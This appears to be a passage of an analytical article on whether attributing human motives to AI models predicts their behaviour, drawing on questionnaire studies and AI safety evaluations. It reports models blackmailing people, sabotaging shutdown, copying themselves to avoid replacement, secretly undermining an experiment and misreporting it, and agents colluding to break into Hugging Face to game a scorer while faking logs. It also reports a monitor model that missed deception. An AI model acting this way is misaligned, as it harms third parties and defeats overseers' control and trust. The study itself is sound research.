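Myers and Everett explain that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down, because it can't achieve the goal once somebody switches it off. An observer who thinks the model wanted to survive in order to finish its work is therefore describing survival as a means, and the motive is whatever the work was for. Self-preservation is a poor explanation for the email about the drug trial whether survival is the motive or only a means, since a model that reports its own operator gives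 the operator a reason to replace it.

### What "the same categories" means on a questionnaire

If researchers gave people the twelve statements about a model and compared the averages with Dr Bauer's, the comparison could still mislead. They would first have to show measurement invariance, which means that the statements measure the same thing in the same way for both. Statisticians usually describe a person's rating of a statement like this:

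rating = baseline + loading × perceived motive + error

The perceived motive is how strongly a person thinks the agent had a given motive. Researchers estimate it from the person's ratings of several statements. A statement's loading is how much its rating rises when the perceived motive rises by one unit, and its baseline is its rating when the perceived motive is at a fixed reference level.

Researchers first check whether the statements form the same groups for a model as they did for Dr Bauer, where there were four groups of three. For a model, "wanted to do the right thing" and "wanted to help others" might fall into one group, because people might take both to mean that the system worked as intended. Duty and helping would then not be separate categories for models, whatever the averages were.

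The loadings may also differ. "Wanted to humiliate others" may be a good sign of perceived malice in a physician, but people might hesitate to agree with it even about a model they consider hostile, because they doubt that a machine cares about anyone's dignity. The item's loading would then be lower for the model, and a rise of two points for Dr Bauer and one point for the model could reflect the same increase in perceived malice.

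Finally, researchers can compare averages only if the baselines match. Suppose people see as much self-interest in a model as in Dr Bauer, but find it odd to say that a model has interests, and so rate "wanted to pursue its own interests" 1.5 points lower for the model. The average of the three individualistic statements would then be half a point lower, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that people consider the model less selfish than Dr Bauer.

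A low baseline in this sense differs from a low prior. People with a low prior for self-interest think the model is less likely to be selfish, so they should rate all three statements lower. Odd wording usually affects one statement more than the others, which is how researchers can detect it. If all three sounded equally odd for a machine, researchers couldn't separate the two explanations from the ratings alone and would need other evidence, such as what people write in their own words.

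It isn't enough for the statements within a group to agree with one another. Wu and Dreher measured this agreement with Cronbach's alpha, where 1 means perfect consistency. Alpha ranged from 0.82 to 0.97 when people rated Dr Bauer and from 0.82 to 0.99 when language models did, although the models' ratings of his motives were quite different from people's.

### Replacing Dr Bauer with a model

The missing experiment could reuse the original study's story about fraud in a hospital. Half of the participants would read about Dr Bauer, and the other half about a language model that checks bills. Dr Bauer or the model would find out about Dr Schmitt's false bills and respond in one of the same four ways as in that study. Participants would first explain in their own words why Dr Bauer or the model responded that way. They would then rate the twelve statements and some new ones about following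 instructions, pleasing others, raising a score or performance rating, and staying in operation or keeping one's job. Both groups should rate the new statements, since people may also think that a physician was just following his hospital's rules.

A physician who knows about a fraud and says nothing has made a choice, but people may assume that a silent model didn't notice the fraud. The story should therefore say that the model recorded the overcharging in its notes. Participants also need to be able to answer that a statement doesn't apply. Otherwise, someone who thinks the model had no motive and someone who thinks it had a motive that wasn't selfish would both choose "strongly disagree". The story should also give Dr Bauer and the model the same instructions, or people could explain the model's act by instructions that he never received.

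The newspaper version would separate the views best. When Dr Bauer tells the compliance department, people see little malice in him (2.13 on the scale from 1 to 6), so a low rating for the model would do little to separate the views. The first row of the table gives the actual averages for Dr Bauer when he goes to a newspaper. The other rows are guesses at the pattern each view implies for a model that does the same.

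| Agent and view | Deontic | Prosocial | Individualistic | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Bauer | 3.5 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Model: people read it as a person | About 3.5 | About 2.7 | About 3.7 | About 3.7 |
| Model: people think selfishness and malice unlikely | 4 to 5 | About 3 | About 2 | About 2 |
| Model: people see no motive of its own | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
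| Model: people attribute the motive to the company | Depends on the owner | Depends on the owner | Depends on the owner | Depends on the owner |
| Model: people are speaking figuratively | As for a person, until asked whether it really wanted this | Same | Same | Same |

The researchers would also have to vary who owns the model, as in the electricity tariff example. A rival hospital that ran the model would have an obvious reason to leak the story. They should also look at more than the averages. If half the participants see as much malice in the model as in Dr Bauer and the other half see almost none, the average will resemble that of people with a low prior, even though nobody holds that view.

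A physician who reports a colleague risks his career, which may be one reason people credit him with a sense of duty. A model has no career, so it might get less credit even from people who see it as a person. Researchers could check this by telling some participants that the hospital had threatened to switch the model off if it ever contacted outsiders. Participants who think the model wants to stay in operation should then give it more credit for reporting the fraud.

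Such an experiment would be affordable. Researchers need about 98 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between two groups, or nearly 800 people for the eight basic groups. Testing different owners, instructions or risks would take more people.

### Why language models can't take the participants' place

Having language models play the participants, as researchers increasingly do, would cost even less, but two studies from 2026 found that models differ from people most in the ratings this experiment depends on. Wu and Dreher had five models answer the questionnaire about Dr Bauer as people of various ages, genders and occupations. The table shows how much the ratings rose or fell when Dr Bauer disclosed the fraud in any way instead of keeping silent.

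| Who rated Dr Bauer | Moral character | Prosocial | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.23 | −0.01 | +0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.12 | +1.74 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | +2.27 | +2.60 | −0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.21 | +2.15 | +0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.62 | +0.65 | +0.26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +2.61 | +3.52 | −0.38 |

All five models rated Dr Bauer's moral character higher when he spoke up, as people did. Every model also rated him as more eager to help, but people did not. On average, the models rated competitive motives 1.07 points lower than people did, and individualistic motives 0.91 lower. A researcher who looked only at moral character might miss these differences and accept the models as substitutes for people.

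Newer models do much the same. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, put the questions to Gemma 4 12B and four recent Claude models. When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, all of them rated him more prosocial, less selfish and less malicious than people did. Gemma, at least, didn't rate him more favourably across the board, since it gave him lower ratings than people did on all four motives when he stayed silent.

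The difference also appeared without a questionnaire. Wu and Shi gave Gemma the earlier story about Stephan and the insurance company and asked it to complete a sentence about what he wanted. Depending on what Stephan did, between 8.5 and 16.3 per cent of people's answers mentioned a competitive motive, compared with at most 1 per cent of Gemma's. When the researchers added a sentence that gave Stephan a grudge, Gemma mentioned such a motive in 55 to 93 per cent of its answers. Gemma could evidently recognise malice when the story gave a reason for it, but rarely suggested it otherwise.

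A language model also sorted all these answers, including those that people had written. It coded 72 to 74 per cent of people's answers as mentioning duty when Stephan told the compliance department or the regulator. The original human coders found duty in only 31 per cent of answers across all four versions, which is too low to be consistent with the model's figures unless the groups were very unequal in size. The model probably coded more answers as duty than the human coders had. This shouldn't affect the gap in malice much, but it shows how the same leaning can also enter a study when the answers are coded.

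Wu and Shi then examined whether Gemma attributed malice to Dr Bauer internally but left it out of its ratings. They trained a linear probe, a simple statistical test, to detect each motive in the model's internal activity, and put the results on the same scale as the ratings. On this scale, 0 matches texts that state the opposite motive and 1 matches texts that state the motive itself. When Dr Bauer told the compliance department, the probe result for malice was 0.10 and the rating was −0.02, a difference too small to be reliable. For duty, the probe result was 0.69 and the rating was 1.18, and for helping they were 0.05 and 0.79. Gemma's internal activity apparently showed little malice, and its ratings for duty and helping were higher than its internal activity indicated.

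If simulated participants are too charitable to both Dr Bauer and a model whistleblower, the difference between their ratings of the two is correct only if the bias is equal. Nobody knows whether it is, and finding out would require the human experiment that the simulation was supposed to replace. People also already saw little malice in Dr Bauer when he went to the compliance department, so a simulated participant who rates him a point lower has little room left on the scale to rate a model lower still.

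Simulated participants would be even less useful for testing measurement invariance, which depends on differences between the people who answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same deontic ratings in every simulated role when Dr Bauer told the compliance department or the authorities, so Wu and Dreher had no variation to analyse in those cases. Changing the age or student status of the role barely affected any model's ratings. In the proposed experiment, one language model would also be judging another, and its answers might largely repeat what its developers had trained it to say about AI.

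## Whether familiar motives predict what models do

People attribute motives largely to predict what others will do, so we can judge their guesses about a language model's motives by how well those guesses predict its behavior. Someone who says that a model blackmailed an engineer because it wanted to survive should be able to say when it would and wouldn't do so again.

### Four accounts of a model's motives

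Interpretivists think a motive is real if ascribing it predicts behaviour well enough. This turns Dennett's intentional stance into a theory of what motives are. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein have considered whether ChatGPT meets this standard, and leave open whether its dispositions to act are stable enough. Shevlin (2026) defends a related view in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*. He calls belief and desire "shallow" concepts, meaning that whether something has them depends little on how it is built. He also thinks they can come in degrees, so a model could have something like a desire, but to a lesser degree than a person does.

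Murray Shanahan and colleagues think of a chatbot as playing a character. On this view, if it begs not to be switched off, the character wants to live, and the model is only producing what such a character would say. This is an account of what the model is doing, whereas Clark and Fischer's comparison of robots with puppets was about what users think they are doing. Shevlin objects that playing a role usually requires someone to play it, so the account is incomplete until its defenders explain who or what plays the character.

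Sceptics say that talk of motives goes beyond the evidence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on whether models "scheme" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and stories like this impressed people before anyone had worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later analysed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting him without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues do not deny that models might scheme, but they see the same faults in research on AI: too many anecdotes, too few control conditions, unclear theories, and words such as "pretending" that the results don't justify.

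In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton defends the argument, which Myers and Everett also describe, that an agent will try to survive as a means to its other goals. Another sceptic, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, replies that people don't behave like this. Someone fetching a cup of coffee doesn't start by accumulating resources and making sure nobody can stop him.

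According to the last account, training would give models motives with no everyday name, such as seeking a pass from a grader for its own sake. Summerfield and colleagues accept that training can go wrong in this way, and cite a large literature on systems that exploit a badly specified reward. Researchers would have to look at the training itself to show that this had happened in a particular case. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wants independent investigators to find out whether specific training runs reinforced a misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

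### How to tell rival motives apart

People who hold any of these views can agree to test motives by changing the situation so that rival motives predict different behaviour. Suppose that a model that wants to survive and a model that wants to finish its work would each blackmail someone 80 per cent of the time. If we see a model do so, we learn nothing about which of the two motives it has. But if we can find a situation in which the first would blackmail someone 80 per cent of the time and the second only 5 per cent, a single act of blackmail multiplies the odds that the model wants to survive, rather than to finish its work, by 16.

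The observer has to make her prediction before she sees what the model does. If a model lets itself be switched off and she then decides it was only waiting for a better opportunity, no result could be evidence against its having a will to survive.

If attributing a motive to a model correctly predicted its behavior, an interpretivist would take that as evidence that the model has the motive. Someone who thinks the model is playing a character would expect the prediction to hold only while the model stays in character. Summerfield and colleagues give the example of an actor who plays a gangster and then goes home.

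### Blackmail

In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail tests, the model could have made threats because it wanted to survive, which is the obvious explanation, or to protect the goal its instructions told it to pursue. The fictional company it worked for was giving up that goal.

Anthropic therefore varied the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals separately. The two motives predict the following:

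| What the model learns | If it wants to stay in operation | If it wants to achieve its assigned goal |
|---|---|---|
| It will be replaced and the company is dropping its goal | Blackmail | Blackmail |
| It will be replaced by a system with the same goal | Blackmail | No blackmail |
| It will stay, but the company is dropping its goal | No blackmail | Blackmail |
| Neither | No blackmail | No blackmail |

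Anthropic found that either the threat or the conflict alone could lead some models to do something harmful. Neither motive alone explains this. A model might have both, as a person might, or it might be acting like an AI in a story, since both situations are familiar from fiction. Summerfield and colleagues also point out that the scenario ruled out other ways to achieve the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The tests are therefore little evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

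#### Where the behaviour came from

A year later, in *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) considered three explanations for the behaviour. Anthropic might have rewarded it by accident while training the model to be helpful and harmless. It might have been a side effect of training meant to make the model more capable. Or the safety training might not have covered this kind of situation, so the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text.

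Kutasov and colleagues favour the last explanation. They think the model treated its instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. Most of the safety training for the Claude 4 models was ordinary chat, which had not prepared them to act on their own with access to a company's email.

The best evidence for this comes from a similar test in which the model could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. A model that wanted to survive would have the same reason to act under any name, but a model playing a character might well behave differently if the character changed. However, Claude Sonnet 4 still misbehaved quite often under its own name.

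Training the model on different stories also changed its behaviour. The researchers used fiction about AIs that behave well, together with documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. With a large collection of these texts, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

Another set of experiments tested whether models would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 initially did so at an average rate of 22 per cent across the three tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced this only to 15 per cent, but examples in which the AI also discussed its ethics and values reduced it to about 3 per cent. Conversations in which the AI advised a user on an ethical dilemma worked equally well with a small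 fraction of the text. Training on advice about other people's dilemmas seems unlikely to remove a model's wish to survive, so such a wish may not explain the behaviour.

These results don't prove where the blackmail came from, because a remedy can work without addressing the cause. Training in good conduct might also restrain a model that had learned to value survival in some other way. Kutasov and colleagues also point out that the improvement lasted through later training with rewards, and misbehaviour continued to fall. If rewards had caused the blackmail, we would expect more training with rewards to make it worse. This is evidence against a motive learned from rewards, at least here, but Anthropic was studying its own training, and other developers' models may differ.

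#### After the blackmail stopped

Anthropic says that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer blackmail anyone in the test, according to The Jerusalem Post. This does not necessarily mean that they have lost a motive. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or later models in situations far from its training. Its good behaviour in the test therefore did not reliably predict its behaviour elsewhere.

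Self-preservation also looks less useful as a general explanation when models face a different conflict. In the blackmail tests, the model acted against people who represented the company. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes experiments in which the company's interests conflict with the law, and reports that AI agents explicitly covered up fraud and violent crime. Anyone who had concluded from the blackmail that models put themselves before their employers would have had no reason to expect this, and would have predicted it better by assuming obedience or loyalty to the company.

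### Shutdown

In other tests from 2025, the safety organisation Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through to let themselves be shut down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown command, sometimes even after being explicitly told not to.

The models had two conflicting instructions, to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown, so their behavior need not reflect self-preservation. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing such conflicts with a harmless story. Researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert and then inform it that another is better. The conflict would have the same form, but nobody would conclude that the model was dangerous if it wavered between the two.

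A more direct test is to tell the model that allowing the shutdown takes priority over finishing its maths. A model that blocked the shutdown to finish the task should then stop resisting, while one that wants to survive should continue. When researchers at Google DeepMind clarified the instructions this way, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested, which included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. In that test, a motive to finish the task predicted those models' behaviour better than a motive to survive.

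In Palisade's later experiments, some models still interfered with the shutdown despite explicit instructions to allow it. How often they did so depended on how strongly the instructions emphasised allowing shutdown and how much the wording evoked self-preservation. So confusion about priorities may not explain every case. But the effect of the wording doesn't settle whether these models wanted to survive, because talk of survival could also prompt a model to play a character who wants to.

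Hinton's argument is compatible with the DeepMind result, because a model that protects itself only as a means to its goal has no reason to do so once the goal includes letting itself be shut down. But the result counts against his stronger claim that models "want to survive like we do". Quanta Magazine examines a case much like the one he described in a lecture, in which a chatbot copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced. A company email had explained how it could copy itself, and the researchers had told it to achieve its goal at all costs and treat nothing else as important, instructions that a person who wanted to live wouldn't need.

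### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to use a particular flaw to break into a practice program and bring back a piece of data as proof. ExploitGym's creators estimate that this is impossible for about 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face.

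OpenAI gave outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research access to about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the program that scored the exercises worked, and less at stealing the answers.

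The agents already knew how to produce the required data without breaking into anything, but they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check their records and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. In fact, OpenAI had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the data.

This is a good case for the interpretivists. Someone who knew only that the agents wanted to pass would have expected them to submit the data. To understand why they attacked another company instead, she would also have to ascribe a false belief to them. People explain one another in the same way, for example when they see a man search his coat for keys he left in the door.

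#### What the agents seemed to want

The investigators had an AI system read the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list each agent's apparent reasons for joining. An agent could have several.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
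| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main reason for around 60 per cent of them was to understand or gain access to the scorer, and for roughly 30 per cent it was to find solutions or records. The investigators did not have time to check this analysis carefully, and they believe the two reasons were often hard to tell apart.

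In a comment on one investigator's post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, a reader suggests that the agents may just have been trying very hard to complete the task. But the task required them to use a particular flaw, and many had realised that this was impossible. These agents were trying to get the task marked as complete, which is ordinarily called cheating and is closer to what we would expect of a motive learned from rewards.

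#### Helping and duty

Trying to pass doesn't explain everything the agents did. They often shared discoveries that didn't help with their own exercises, and the investigators did not notice any free-riding. Some agents also risked ruining their own chances by running experiments to get information for others.

The agents seem to have considered what they stood to lose, however. Many of the volunteers had already seen the answer to their own exercise and so expected the scorer to fail them anyway. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent prepared a risky experiment but abandoned it minutes before submitting its work, because it judged that the danger to its own result outweighed the benefit. A person who wanted to help colleagues but cared more about passing might have done the same.

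The agents may have helped one another for less flattering reasons. They may have taken one another's requests as instructions. They may also have been following a habit that was rewarded in training, since a researcher told the investigators that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

Duty would have been a poor predictor of what the agents did. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely limited their actions. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. An observer who had read that Claude Opus 4 reported a falsified drug trial to the authorities might have expected at least one of the 1,200 agents to report the break-in. These were different models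 with different instructions, though, so the comparison is mainly a reason not to treat "language models" as a single character.

Moral concerns did sometimes change the agents' behavior. One agent wanted to email the owner of a dataset to ask for access, and consulted the others first. Another vetoed the email because it considered sending it to be manipulation of a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. We would be puzzled by a person who was breaking into a company's servers but thought it wrong to send that email.

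#### The missing experiment

The investigators could not run the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had withdrawn it after the incident. They therefore couldn't vary its situation, for example by telling the agents that nobody would check how they had obtained the data. If told this, agents that only wanted to pass should submit the data and stop, while agents that wanted to explore, or to help others gain access to more systems, should have some reason to continue.

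Events provided a rough version of this test. One leading agent had treated Hugging Face's systems as a possible route to the practice programs, and it seemed to pursue this less once others found no connection. By 12 July the attack had revealed little that would help trick the scorer, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply that day. We would expect this if the agents wanted to pass. But many of them had stopped running at the same moment early that day, probably for some external reason, so activity would have fallen anyway.

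### Human text and small changes of wording

One reason to expect human motives in language models is that much of the text they learn from shows how people who want revenge, money or approval behave. Even Summerfield and colleagues, who are sceptical about much of the evidence, think it reasonable to assume that models can copy human schemes and adapt them to new situations. By this reasoning, a familiar motive should be a good first guess when predicting what a model will do.

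The blackmail research supports part of this argument. If Kutasov and colleagues are right, the models drew on text, but mainly on stories about AI. We should then ask what a novelist would have an AI do, as well as what a person would do. The answers will often agree, because writers give their machines human motives, but a story also needs conflict. An assistant that accepts its replacement and hands over its files is the more ordinary outcome, but it gives a novelist less to write about.

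Small changes can alter what a model does, which counts against the argument. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in a fictional scenario where the founder of a failing startup had paid himself $35,000 and hidden this from his investors. In one run, the model drafted a misleading reply to an investor and removed the payment from the accounts. In another, it refused to send the investors a false figure. In a third, it sent the false figure but later warned the investors not to rely on it, although the founder had told it to stop acting. Someone who saw only one run might call the model an accomplice, an honest clerk or a whistleblower, depending on which run they saw.

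Models also differ greatly from one another. In another of these simulations, a model could secretly undermine an experiment it had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in more than half of its runs, while ten of the other eleven models never did. A motive that predicts one model's behaviour may therefore be useless for predicting another's. These rates don't show which models are safest, because the researchers had searched for scenarios that would make particular models misbehave.

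Sensitivity to wording doesn't by itself rule out human motives, because people's choices also depend on how a question is worded. It counts against a motive when the motive doesn't explain the change in behavior. Wanting to do its task would explain why a model stops blocking a shutdown when it learns that the shutdown takes priority, but wanting to survive wouldn't explain why a model sabotages research more often when the story calls the model by another name. Familiar motives therefore help an observer think of what a model might do, but she needs evidence about the particular model and situation to judge how likely it is.

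### What a model writes about its own reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but observers can't rely on it to reveal a motive, because it can leave out what influenced the model. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave models a hint about the right answer to a question. The models often switched to that answer, but their reasoning mentioned the hint in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases. So when a motive is missing from a model's reasoning, that is weak evidence that the motive played no part.

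Lynch and colleagues consider a model's written reasoning alongside what it appeared to know, what else it could have done, and how its behaviour changed in similar runs. The reasoning can still be revealing. Before Gemini 3.1 Pro undermined the experiment, it wrote that it should act subtly because cancelling the experiment openly would alert the team. It then told the team the run was a success, and admitted the change only when asked directly.

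A plan that a model writes down and then carries out is better evidence than an explanation it gives later, but a plan shows the model's intention and may not show its motive. Gemini's written plan fits two motives. Gemini had objected that the experiment would harm the model under study, so it may have wanted to protect that model. It may also have been playing a principled rebel, since in the story its manager had overruled its earlier objections.

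The Hugging Face agents' reasoning was also more candid than the record of their actions. About 7 per cent of the records contained faked entries, mostly small tests of ways to fool the scorer. Yet the agents didn't seem to try to disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer with access to the full record could have read it. Wijk and colleagues are not sure why, but one possibility they mention is that OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their written reasoning, so the agents may never have learned to hide it from a scorer. If so, written reasoning may become less reliable once developers reward or penalise its contents. Summerfield and colleagues cite research in which models under such monitoring appeared to learn to hide their intentions.

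The records were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators also had to rely on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of the reasoning. That model had itself produced about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, and the investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For instance, when an agent gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's software an innocent description, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to make clear that the agent had been deceptive. The models that Wu and Shi tested also judged Dr Bauer charitably. The figure of 97 agents out of 100 that wanted information about the scorer is therefore one model's reading of what other models wrote, and any errors may well make the agents look better than they were.
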